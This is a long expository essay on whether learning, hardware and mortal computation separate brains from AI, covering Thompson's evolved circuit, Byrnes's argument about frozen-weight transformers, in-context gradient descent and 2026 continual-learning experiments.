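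Reading is a better test of ordinary learning, since writing is only about 5,000 years old and evolution has had no time to build a brain area for it. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal who had learned to read as children, as adults, or not at all. The better people could read, the more strongly a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responded to written words. The same patch responded slightly less to faces in people who could read. People who grow up without schooling differ from others in many ways besides literacy, but most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, so childhood schooling is unlikely to explain them.

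### How much learning can rebuild

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject the idea, encouraged by these findings, that cortex can become almost anything. They use "reorganisation" to mean that surviving brain tissue takes on a new functional role after blindness, deafness, amputation or a stroke. They re-examined many of the classic studies and concluded that the tissue was mostly using capacities it already had.

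Part of their case concerns how researchers map the cortex. A common method labels each patch with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a patch's response is 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger. The map assigns the patch to the index finger. If the person loses that finger, the response to the middle finger may stay at 6, yet the map will now assign the patch to the middle finger, as though the middle finger had taken it over. Makin and others tested this in 2022 by numbing the index finger of healthy volunteers, and found that its patch already carried information about the neighbouring fingers.

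Researchers built a medical theory of phantom limb pain on such maps. After an amputation, the brain area for the missing limb often responds to neighbouring body parts. Herta Flor and colleagues found that this apparent remapping went along with pain, and that in a small number of patients it receded as the pain did. However, *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses* reports that a systematic review judged the evidence for the link to be limited. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found that phantom pain in people who had lost an arm was independent of the remapping.

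Makin and Krakauer accept that synapses change, but they think experience strengthens or weakens circuits whose basic layout is already there. The reading area fits this account fairly well. It appears in nearly the same place in readers of very different scripts, and Saygin and colleagues found in 2016 that the connections in a child's brain at five, before the child could read, predicted where the area would appear at eight. The ferrets may fit it too, since regions of sensory cortex share much of their layout, and the auditory cortex may have needed only new input.

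So the plasticity reply shows that learned abilities are physical, but not that learning can build any ability regardless of what the brain starts with. If Makin and Krakauer are right, what evolution built limits what a brain can learn in a lifetime. This helps the original argument less than it seems to, because training a network is a different kind of process, in which gradient descent can change every weight from a random start. The limits of training come from the architecture and the training method, and evidence about amputees and blind people doesn't show where those limits lie.

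### Screwdrivers and paper

Loading new weights into a computer changes its physical state, just as learning changes the synapses in a brain. The memory next to a modern AI chip stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. Loading a large language model sets the charge on trillions of these capacitors, and the electric currents in the machine then differ from those another model would produce. How, then, does changing hardware differ from changing software?

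Alan Turing gave an early answer in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He contrasted two ways of changing what a machine does: "screwdriver interference", which means replacing parts, and "paper interference", which means only giving the machine information. He did not think the contrast was very deep, because a universal machine can read a description of any other machine and imitate it. Giving it information can therefore achieve what would otherwise require replacing parts.

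An engineer could turn the exclusive-or network into an ordinary "or" network by raising the threshold of *h*2. She would do this by turning a dial if the network were built from wires and dials, or by typing a new number if it were simulated. The outputs would change in the same way in both cases.

Turing also described an infant's cortex as an unorganised machine that suitable training could organise. Teaching is paper interference in his sense, since a teacher only talks and shows, but it physically changes a child's synapses. His distinction therefore classifies changes by how someone makes them, not by whether the results are physical.

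The philosopher James Moor argued in *Three Myths of Computer Science* (1978) that the line between hardware and software depends on a person's purposes and on what that person can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives some of his reasons. Every program has a physical realisation, even if only a sheet of paper, and some early programs were patterns of levers or wires. A programmer may count the machine's built-in instructions as hardware, while an engineer who builds circuits to carry out those instructions may count many of the machine's physical parts as software.

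Current chips support his view. Abreu (2023), in *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming*, discusses chips modelled on nervous systems, which engineers configure before running a program. One can treat a new configuration as a new physical machine or as a new program on the same machine, and Abreu calls this a design decision by the programmer. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) gives an even clearer case, with two versions of a superconducting chip design. In one, the learned weights are constants, so each comparison with a weight becomes a fixed chain of logic gates. In the other, the chip loads the weights as data. Gradient descent could have found the same weights for both, yet by ordinary standards they are hardware in the first version and software in the second.

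Not everyone accepts Moor's conclusion. William Duncan reports that Peter Suber went further than Moor and treated hardware as a kind of software. Suber argued that every physical object has a pattern, and that someone could always devise a language in which that pattern would be an executable program. By this reasoning a stone is also software, so the word no longer distinguishes some objects from others. Duncan keeps the two apart, defining software as encoded instructions and hardware as an artefact whose function is to carry them out. His definition suits computers, but nobody made the brain to carry out instructions, so it gives little support for calling what evolution produced hardware.

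Moor's criterion allows a sensible version of that claim. A teacher can change what a child knows but not the rules by which the child's neurons grow and adjust their connections, so those rules are hardware relative to the teacher. The genome cannot list the brain's connections, so rules of this kind must be a large part of what evolution supplied. But "hardware" here only means the part that a teacher cannot alter, and someone might still be able to write the same rules into a program.

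### One function in different materials

Whether a program could have the same abilities as a brain depends partly on multiple realisability, the thesis that different physical structures can have the same function. Hilary Putnam made the idea central to the philosophy of mind in the 1960s, when he proposed that pain is a way a system is organised, not a particular kind of tissue. Marr's cash register and the child with a pencil are an everyday example, since both can add numbers.

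Abreu describes a framework, developed by Horsman and colleagues, that makes the thesis precise for computation. A physical machine *M* implements a function *C* if there is an encoding *E* of inputs into physical signals and a decoding *D* of physical signals into outputs such that

*D*(*M*(*E*(*u*))) ≈ *C*(*u*)

for every input *u*. Exclusive-or might use 0 and 5 volts in one machine and the positions of wooden rods in another. The encoding and decoding have to be simple and fixed in advance. Otherwise they could do all the work, and a plain wire would implement exclusive-or if somebody worked out the answer before sending the signal.

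This definition does not imply that every material will work. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) emphasises that hardware constrains which architectures are possible, and architectures constrain which procedures a system can run. A conventional digital computer needs parts that act as logic gates, and a general-purpose analog computer needs parts that integrate signals continuously. But those integrators can be electronic amplifiers or balls rolling on a spinning disc.

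The physicists Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, think the distinction between hardware and software doesn't fit brains at all. To show how much a brain's physics matters, they imagine creatures on another planet that evolved the ability to produce and detect laser light. The human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation, but these creatures could send signals over long distances with little energy, so their brains would probably be laid out very differently from ours. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and Laydevant and colleagues think this did more than neuroscience to shape modern AI.

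This is strong evidence that hardware influences which mechanisms evolution and engineers arrive at. But Laydevant and colleagues also ask neuroscientists to find the principles of intelligence that would hold in any physical hardware. That request makes sense only if some of what brains do is multiply realisable, meaning that different kinds of hardware could do it. They expect the light-using creatures to need prediction to control their movements, as animals on Earth do.

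### Computation that dies with its device

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton gave the opposing view its best-known name, mortal computation. He pointed out that in an ordinary computer, the same weights run on any copy of the hardware, so the knowledge in them survives when one machine breaks. He called such knowledge immortal. Mortal computation would instead run on a device that learns by using its own peculiarities, such as irregular connections or components that respond unevenly. Its learned settings would be useful only on that device and would be lost with it.

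Two analog chips can compute the same function, but the settings that work on one may fail on the other. Suppose both run the exclusive-or network. On chip A, a stored setting of 1 produces an actual weight of 1. On chip B, the components conduct poorly and the same setting produces 0.7. If A's settings are copied to B, *h*2 receives 1.4 instead of 2 when both inputs are on. That is below its threshold of 1.5, so it doesn't fire, and chip B computes "or". If B then learns its own settings, it may reach 1.4 on the connections into *h*2, which produces weights of 0.98, and it computes exclusive-or correctly. In a larger network, copying B's settings back to A could cause new errors.

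Engineers who build analog chips run into this problem. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), the components that store weights vary from device to device and are hard to set accurately, so a network loses accuracy when engineers copy it onto such hardware. They have to train or at least fine-tune the network on the particular system that will run it, and even then its weights may drift.

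Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, turn the idea into a programme for AI. They argue that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation. One reason is energy. The other is that living things behave intelligently because they must survive in surroundings that could destroy them, and a system whose knowledge depends on its body would face the same pressure. They acknowledge that mortal programs could be brittle and would not run on just any machine.

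Their second reason concerns why a system would come to act intelligently, so it is again an argument from origin. The need to survive may well explain how animals got their abilities, but a mechanism that arose under that pressure could also arise in another way. A designer could also make an ordinary program depend on keeping its battery charged.

### Thompson's circuit

In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex gave the best-known demonstration of a computation tied to its hardware. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections depend on a string of bits that the user loads. The chip had to distinguish a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

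Thompson allowed the circuit 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played both tones and scored the string by how far apart the circuit's average output voltages were for the two tones. He bred the best strings by exchanging bits between parents and mutating bits at random, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations. This took some 250,000 trials, out of 2^1800 possible strings. The final circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

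An engineer would have found the task awkward with so few parts. Digital designs normally have a clock, which gives every signal time to settle at 0 or 1 before the next step uses it, but Thompson supplied none. The cells react within billionths of a second and the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly, so the circuit had to use fast parts to distinguish much slower signals. Designers also avoid relying on voltages between 0 and 1, on the exact delay in each cell, or on stray influences between cells that are not wired together. Selection scored only the output, so it did not penalize circuits that used these properties.

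Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells one at a time to see which mattered, and found that about two-thirds did not. But a few cells that did matter had no wired path to the output, and he suspected they acted through the power supply or some other unintended route. The circuit worked only within a range of about 10 °C. When he loaded the same bits onto a different part of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored it.

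The case calls for an addition to the equation in which a network's output depends on its input *x*, architecture *A* and weights *W*. Thompson's 1,800 bits correspond to *W*, and they did not fix the output by themselves. If φ stands for the physical properties of the particular chip, including its temperature, the equation becomes

*y* = *f*(*x*, *A*, *W*, φ).

Ordinary digital computers are designed to make φ irrelevant, but it mattered in Thompson's circuit and presumably matters in a brain. The right-hand side of the equation still does not include the training history, so the case supports the view that the present mechanism determines the output, provided that the description of the mechanism includes the physics the circuit relies on.

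Evolution can also produce circuits that do not depend on one particular chip. Thompson's earlier circuits depended on one chip because he had tested candidates only on that chip. In later work, he scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and obtained circuits that worked under all of those conditions.

### Copying, energy and what a digital computer can compute

People have drawn three different conclusions from cases like these: that nobody can copy the computation exactly, that it uses less energy, and that no digital computer could compute the same thing.

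There is good evidence for the claim about copying. Thompson's circuit lost accuracy after moving a few millimetres, and engineers who build analog chips have to repeat the training for every system. Copying a brain is harder still, because nobody can read out all of a person's synapses, and they would not match another person's neurons anyway. Although the settings are hard to copy, Hinton pointed out that one device can learn to give the same answers as another by training on its outputs. This is called distillation, and teaching does something similar between people. The resulting copy is approximate and takes time to make. Ordinary software can also disappear if every copy is gone and nobody remembers the algorithm, as the philosopher Nurbay Irmak observed, but a mortal computation only ever has one copy.

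The claim that mortal computation saves energy is promising but less settled. Ororbia and Friston start from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is the same for brains and computers, so it gives neither an advantage. They argue more practically that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much energy as calculating with it, and that a device that computes where it stores its weights avoids this energy use. Hinton suggested that mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

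Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to Ororbia and Friston. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, less than a three-hundredth as much. This comparison leaves out the energy that evolution used. It also leaves out an advantage of immortality, since a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

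It is also unclear how much of the energy saving requires mortality. In the design for superconducting chips, loadable weights needed 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as weights built into the circuit, plus storage. Yet a factory could produce any number of identical chips with the weights built in. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes an "ADC wall" in analog hardware, where converting analog signals into digital ones can take more energy than the analog computation itself. Energy still matters to the dispute because it limits which training processes can be run, and therefore what can be learned in practice.

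Thompson's circuit gives no support to the claim that brains, or devices like his, compute something beyond any digital computer. Nobody could copy the circuit's mechanism exactly, but a simple program can do the same task. A computer that samples the input 40,000 times a second can tell the two tones apart by counting the samples in each cycle, about 40 for the slow tone and 4 for the fast one.

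Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, comes closest to defending the claim, as part of an argument about consciousness. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it combines standard operations, such as those in a processor's instruction set, and as mortal otherwise. Any system that carries out an immortal computation must be able to perform those operations. Many animals cannot run an instruction set, so on this definition they do not carry out the computations of any program.

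Oddly, this definition implies that a fixed adding circuit would not be carrying out the same computation as a program that adds, even if the two always gave the same sums, because the circuit cannot run an instruction set either. Kleiner separates the question of what kind of process a computation is from that of which functions a machine can calculate, and addresses only the first. Kleiner also notes that Hinton's idea has a modest reading, in which a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer knows. That reading is enough to explain everything Thompson observed.

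Abreu also claims that Turing machines cannot implement programs that learn or interact with their surroundings. This is true if a Turing machine must receive all its input at the start and eventually halt. But ordinary digital computers take in new input while they run and save what they have learned, so the claim does not show that they cannot compute what brains compute.

Some mathematical models of neural networks can compute more than Turing machines can. Siegelmann and Sontag described one in the 1990s, with weights that can be any real number. Its extra power comes from weights with infinitely many digits, which can encode answers that no program could compute. Physical devices don't have such weights. If a signal ranges over 1 volt and noise disturbs it by about a thousandth of a volt, a device can reliably distinguish only about 1,000 levels, and 10 binary digits are enough to record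 the signal's level. Maass and Orponen proved in 1998 that realistic noise removes the advantage of such networks.

Small errors in a simulation would probably grow until, in any one run, the simulated brain and the real one did different things. But Abreu notes that real neurons also fire differently from one trial to the next, even when the experiment is identical, and the brain still behaves reliably. An ability that survives so much variation in its own hardware is unlikely to depend on digits that a computer would have to round off.

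## Whether a system with fixed weights can do what learning does

Digital hardware doesn't prevent a machine from changing with experience as a brain does, but most deployed language models don't change. Developers train them, freeze the weights and release them, and after that only the input text varies. People who think brains have an enduring advantage over current AI often point to continual learning, which is lasting improvement through experience during use. This argument works only if a model with frozen weights could not get the same result by reading, reasoning and taking notes.

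### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes had predicted that human-level AI would have to keep learning while in use, and in March 2026 he argued that training a system to imitate a continual learner cannot produce one. His main examples of continual learners are the human brain, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and the deep Q network, which learns Atari games by trial and error. Each has one procedure for choosing an action and another for permanently changing its connections or weights, and each improves the longer it runs.

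Byrnes distinguishes learning from keeping track of information. He says no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old who has spent 20 years becoming an expert.

Byrnes argues from a hypothetical case in which someone records a deep Q network over a million rounds of learning the game Breakout, trains a transformer to predict the network's moves, and then freezes the transformer's weights.

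1. The deep Q network improves because its learning algorithm keeps changing its weights.
2. The frozen transformer cannot change its own weights, so to improve in the same way it would have to represent the other network's changing weights in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading.
3. Training can only find functions that a transformer is able to compute in one pass, or in some thousands of passes if it writes out its reasoning. Byrnes thinks none of these comes close to running a different large learning algorithm for millions of updates.
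4. So the transformer may copy the play it saw, but it will not go on to discover the better strategies that the deep Q network would have found with more practice.

He grants that an ideal learner able to search all possible programs would find the deep Q algorithm and run it, but no real computer could carry out that search. In practice, finding out what millions of updates produce requires running them, which means using the learning algorithm itself.

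The argument depends on the third step, which is an unproven judgement about what is practical. Byrnes allows for small amounts of learning. He thinks a language model can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, but not someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data.

### Gradient descent inside a single pass

A network with fixed weights can do some learning, and researchers know how it does so in one simple case. In that case, the prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow the rule *y* = *wx*, and the network has to give *y* for a new *x*. The value of *w* differs from prompt to prompt, so the network cannot store it during training and has to work it out from the pairs.

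Gradient descent would start from a guess and improve it by

*w* ← *w* − *η* Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ,

where *η* is the step size and the sum is the slope of half the total squared error. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope is 5*w* − 10. With a step size of 0.1, each step turns *w* into 0.5*w* + 1.

| Layers | Value of *w* | Error left on the two pairs | Prediction for *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
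| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The correct value of *w* is 2, which gives a prediction of 6. An attention layer can perform each step without computing *w* explicitly. It multiplies the new input, 3, by the two example inputs to get 3 and 6, multiplies these by the example answers to get 6 and 24, adds them and scales the total by 0.1. The result is 3, the same prediction that *w* = 1 would give. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the examples from the example answers, leaving 1 and 2. The next layer repeats the calculation with these remainders in place of the answers and adds 1.5 to the prediction.

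This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). They also trained transformers on random problems of this kind, with ten examples of ten numbers each, to see whether training would produce the same construction. A trained single layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and its weights closely matched the hand-derived ones. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this type can do no better than one such step on random linear problems.

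Depth therefore limits the number of steps. In the example, each layer halves the remaining distance to 2, so 11 layers bring *w* within 0.001. A step size of 0.2 would have reached 2 in one step. But the step size is part of the frozen weights, and 0.2 would overshoot to 4 on the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6). Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper networks partly overcame this by learning to correct for the shape of the error, so they needed fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

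These results hold for small regression problems and a simplified kind of attention that omits softmax, the operation standard transformers use to turn scores into shares adding up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues expected the results to explain only part of what language models do with their prompts. Byrnes himself cites the work as evidence that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates. If a model with 100 layers gets about 100 steps from each pass, that is far fewer than the million in his example.

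### The linear algebra test

To show what he thinks a frozen model lacks, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions whose answers are not in the books, or develop the subject further.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can make sense of eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or of matrix multiplication without matrices. A textbook sentence about row operations and elementary matrices is gibberish to a reader who knows none of the terms, and the model has a single pass to make sense of it before producing its next token. A person with the same books might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, until the sentence became easy.

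One critic replied that stored activations can play the part of updated weights. When a transformer reads a token, each layer saves two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens consult through attention. In the simplified attention of the worked example, the equivalence is exact. If a layer has weights *W* and has saved keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ, its output for an input *x* is

*Wx* + Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *x*) = (*W* + Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*x*.

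So the text adds a correction to the weights while it is in the prompt. In the example, *W* was 0 and the first layer's correction was 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.

Byrnes answered that information in a transformer only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so the fourth layer cannot use what the seventh layer computed about an earlier token. A longer textbook therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it does not let the model build an idea on a longer chain of earlier ones.

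The critic also replied that written notes remove this limit, since the theorems about chain of thought show that a transformer can perform far more sequential steps when it reads back its own text. The model could write an explanation of matrices in terms it can already handle, then use that explanation to work out the next idea.

Byrnes does not think this helps, because the notes are only more text to the model. Every pass starts at the first layer with the same weights, so a note about eigenvectors is as unintelligible as the textbook was. He adds that if the woman who had learned linear algebra could send her notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn from them.

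Suppose, as an illustration of the disagreement, that a question rests on a chain of 30 new ideas, and the model needs five layers to grasp each one from a textbook. The chain would take 150 layers, too many for a model with 100. If good notes let the model grasp each idea in two layers, the chain would take 60 and would fit. The critic thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such notes, for instance by choosing analogies that suit it and noticing when an explanation has failed. Byrnes thinks no text could reduce the number of layers enough.

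Byrnes has to be claiming that no realistic training process leads to a model that learns new fields from its own notes. His conclusion would be wrong as a claim about what transformers can express, because a model that writes enough notes could carry out a learning algorithm line by line. He accepts this but calls it trivial, since a model could emulate a computer without understanding what the computer was doing. A claim about learnability is much harder to prove than one about what transformers can express.

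### Evidence from small models and old books

In at least one case, training produces a model that learns through the notes it writes. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a one-layer transformer that had to recover the hidden numbers behind a set of examples. When it must answer at once, the best such model performs only one step of gradient descent and makes large errors. They then trained the transformer on texts that listed the estimate after every step, and proved that training converges to a model that writes an estimate, reads it back, improves it and repeats this until the answer is almost exact. The trained model also works on examples it has not seen.

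This model reads its notes afresh at every pass and still makes progress, because each note holds the complete state of the calculation. So Byrnes's conclusion doesn't follow just from a model starting again at the first layer. But Huang and colleagues studied a favourable case. They used simplified attention and random data, the notes were lists of exact numbers rather than sentences, and the training texts showed the algorithm the model had to run. Notes of this kind also become enormous. Recording the state of a learner with a million weights through a million updates would take a trillion numbers. Useful notes on linear algebra would have to be much shorter, and the proof doesn't show that a model can learn to write them.

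Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra test, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a similar experiment in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models only on English text from before 1931, the largest with 13 billion weights. They then showed the models a few short programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, a model was shown a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift.

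These results are what Byrnes would expect, but the test is weak. The models are small, they received examples instead of a textbook, and their training text was full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on uncorrected scans is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Scores rose slowly but steadily with training computation, which is consistent with the critic's view that larger models might succeed. The training data also contained some later text, but that would have helped the models.

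### What imitation, depth and freezing each contribute

Byrnes presents his argument as one about imitation, but much of it applies however a model was trained. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a transformer has the same limited number of layers whether its weights came from imitation, reinforcement learning or anything else. In reply to questions, Byrnes made the broader claim that reinforcement learning could not teach a frozen model to learn continually either.

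Imitation may still add a difficulty, because human writing shows the results of learning but rarely the changes in the writer's brain that led to them. One critic considered this the main point. It fits the other evidence, since Huang and colleagues' model succeeded on texts that listed every update, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding models failed when the decisive steps were missing. Byrnes disagrees, and thinks a model would do just as badly with the private notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped to invent the matrix.

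Several research groups have tried to close this gap by training transformers on complete records of other systems learning. Byrnes is unconvinced by the papers he has read, because a student trained on records of its teacher becoming good at a game may have copied the good play without learning how to learn. A fair test would end the records well before the teacher reached its best and check whether the student went on to overtake it, and he found no such result. One participant reported a tiny success with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. The network imitated a method for choosing among slot machines for 50 steps and went on learning for another 50. That method only has to keep a few running counts, so the example provides little evidence about learning on a larger scale.

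A recurrent architecture would remove the limit on depth. A recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle store another learner's weights there and update them indefinitely. Byrnes accepts this too, but doubts that training would ever produce such a network or that the network would run at a reasonable speed.

Freezing the weights, by contrast, is a choice, and Byrnes's argument does not apply to a system whose developers let it keep training. Developers have several reasons to freeze the weights. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of changing a released model is losing its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and any update puts them in doubt. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file.

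Some companies already update models while people are using them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has trained its Composer model on interactions with users as often as every five hours. Developers also use what they learn from one model's failures to train the next, so a series of models can improve through experience even when no single release does.

### Continual learning in 2026

The oldest obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys a network's ability to do earlier ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this has become less serious because large models pretrained on a lot of text forget much less than small ones. If they didn't, developers could not train one model through so many different stages. The weakest point is now cumulative learning, in which each new skill makes the next one easier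 to learn. A language model can often pick up a task from its prompt, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later tasks.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. Some updated the weights, some rewrote the model's instructions, and others compressed the text it had processed into a small add-on. No method did well on every kind of change.

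In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. A method that rewrites the instructions improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all the gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished all three tasks at or above the starting scores. It trains the model on the new task while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

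The same caution became a weakness when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly copies of Wikipedia, trained the model on facts that had changed from one to the next, and tested it on both these and facts that had stayed the same. They scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 1. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions gave the best score on new facts, 0.24, but lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, was the only method of changing the weights that improved on new facts without losing old ones, but its average gain was just 0.016.

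GRPO did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise, a task with a weak signal. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to 62%, though some of that gain could have come from the model tending to answer "rise" when the market was rising.

In the last experiment, which was closest to ordinary use, models carried out linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. When a model with 32 billion weights kept a playbook of advice from earlier attempts, its success rate on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. The smaller model failed every chain longer than one step until it trained on a stronger model's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones. These models are small by current standards, and *When Does Continual Learning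 Require Learning* warns against reading the results as a ranking of methods.

Even single facts are awkward to add to a model's weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on 20 facts, one after another. Varied examples of a fact helped the models use it in new questions more than repeating the same wording did, so a system that learns from experience may have to rephrase what it reads before training on it.

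A newer approach is to write a document into the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning would take many steps of gradient descent to do this. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI announced in February 2026, instead uses a second network trained to produce the change in one step. The change is a LoRA, a correction made by multiplying two thin tables of numbers. For a weight table with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin tables of width 8 together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full table.

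Byrnes replied that such methods still were not continual learning in his sense. He has a point, because the second network is fixed and must process the document in a limited number of steps. But the correction stays in place, so the model could read the next document with weights that already reflect the last one. Researchers could test whether a long series of corrections would give the model knowledge of a new field.

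*Delta N-gram* (2026) reports a clear failure of another method of this type, which writes text into a built-in memory that a model looks up by short runs of tokens. After the researchers stored 448 worked examples, the model could answer only 23% to 25% of them. They also stored ten long conversations and tested the model with questions about them. The model output "No information available" every time and scored 0.44 out of 100, compared with 56.79 when it had the whole conversation in its prompt. The conversations had left some trace in the memory, but the model could not use it.

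For now, the most practical form of continual learning is for a model to write notes and read them in later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that newer models use such notes better and that this improvement will continue. In its example of a remaining problem, the model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a stored note about apples where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note.

People at the leading companies have been optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The experiments of July to October 2026 described here show progress on particular kinds of change, but not yet the solution Douglas predicted.

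### New theorems and new concepts

Byrnes also claims that language models are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. Writing in March 2026, he thought mathematicians broadly agreed that the models had produced impressive results but no useful new way of thinking about a subject.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on them until mathematicians have read them. Even a Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

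Byrnes's argument does not rule out a language model doing original mathematics. The model's training data contain nearly all of published mathematics, and it can prove a new theorem by combining known concepts in a way nobody has tried. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly argues that a model might reach new insights in a field even if a mathematician would learn the field more efficiently.

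Byrnes predicts that models fail when a prompt contains many unfamiliar concepts that depend on one another. A sound proof would count against him if a model with fixed weights had introduced its own definitions and relied on them through long chains of further results. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians used the definitions in their own work. But if the developers had trained the model further while it worked on the subject, the new concepts could have entered the weights, and the proof would be evidence of what continued training can do, rather than what a frozen model can do with its notes.
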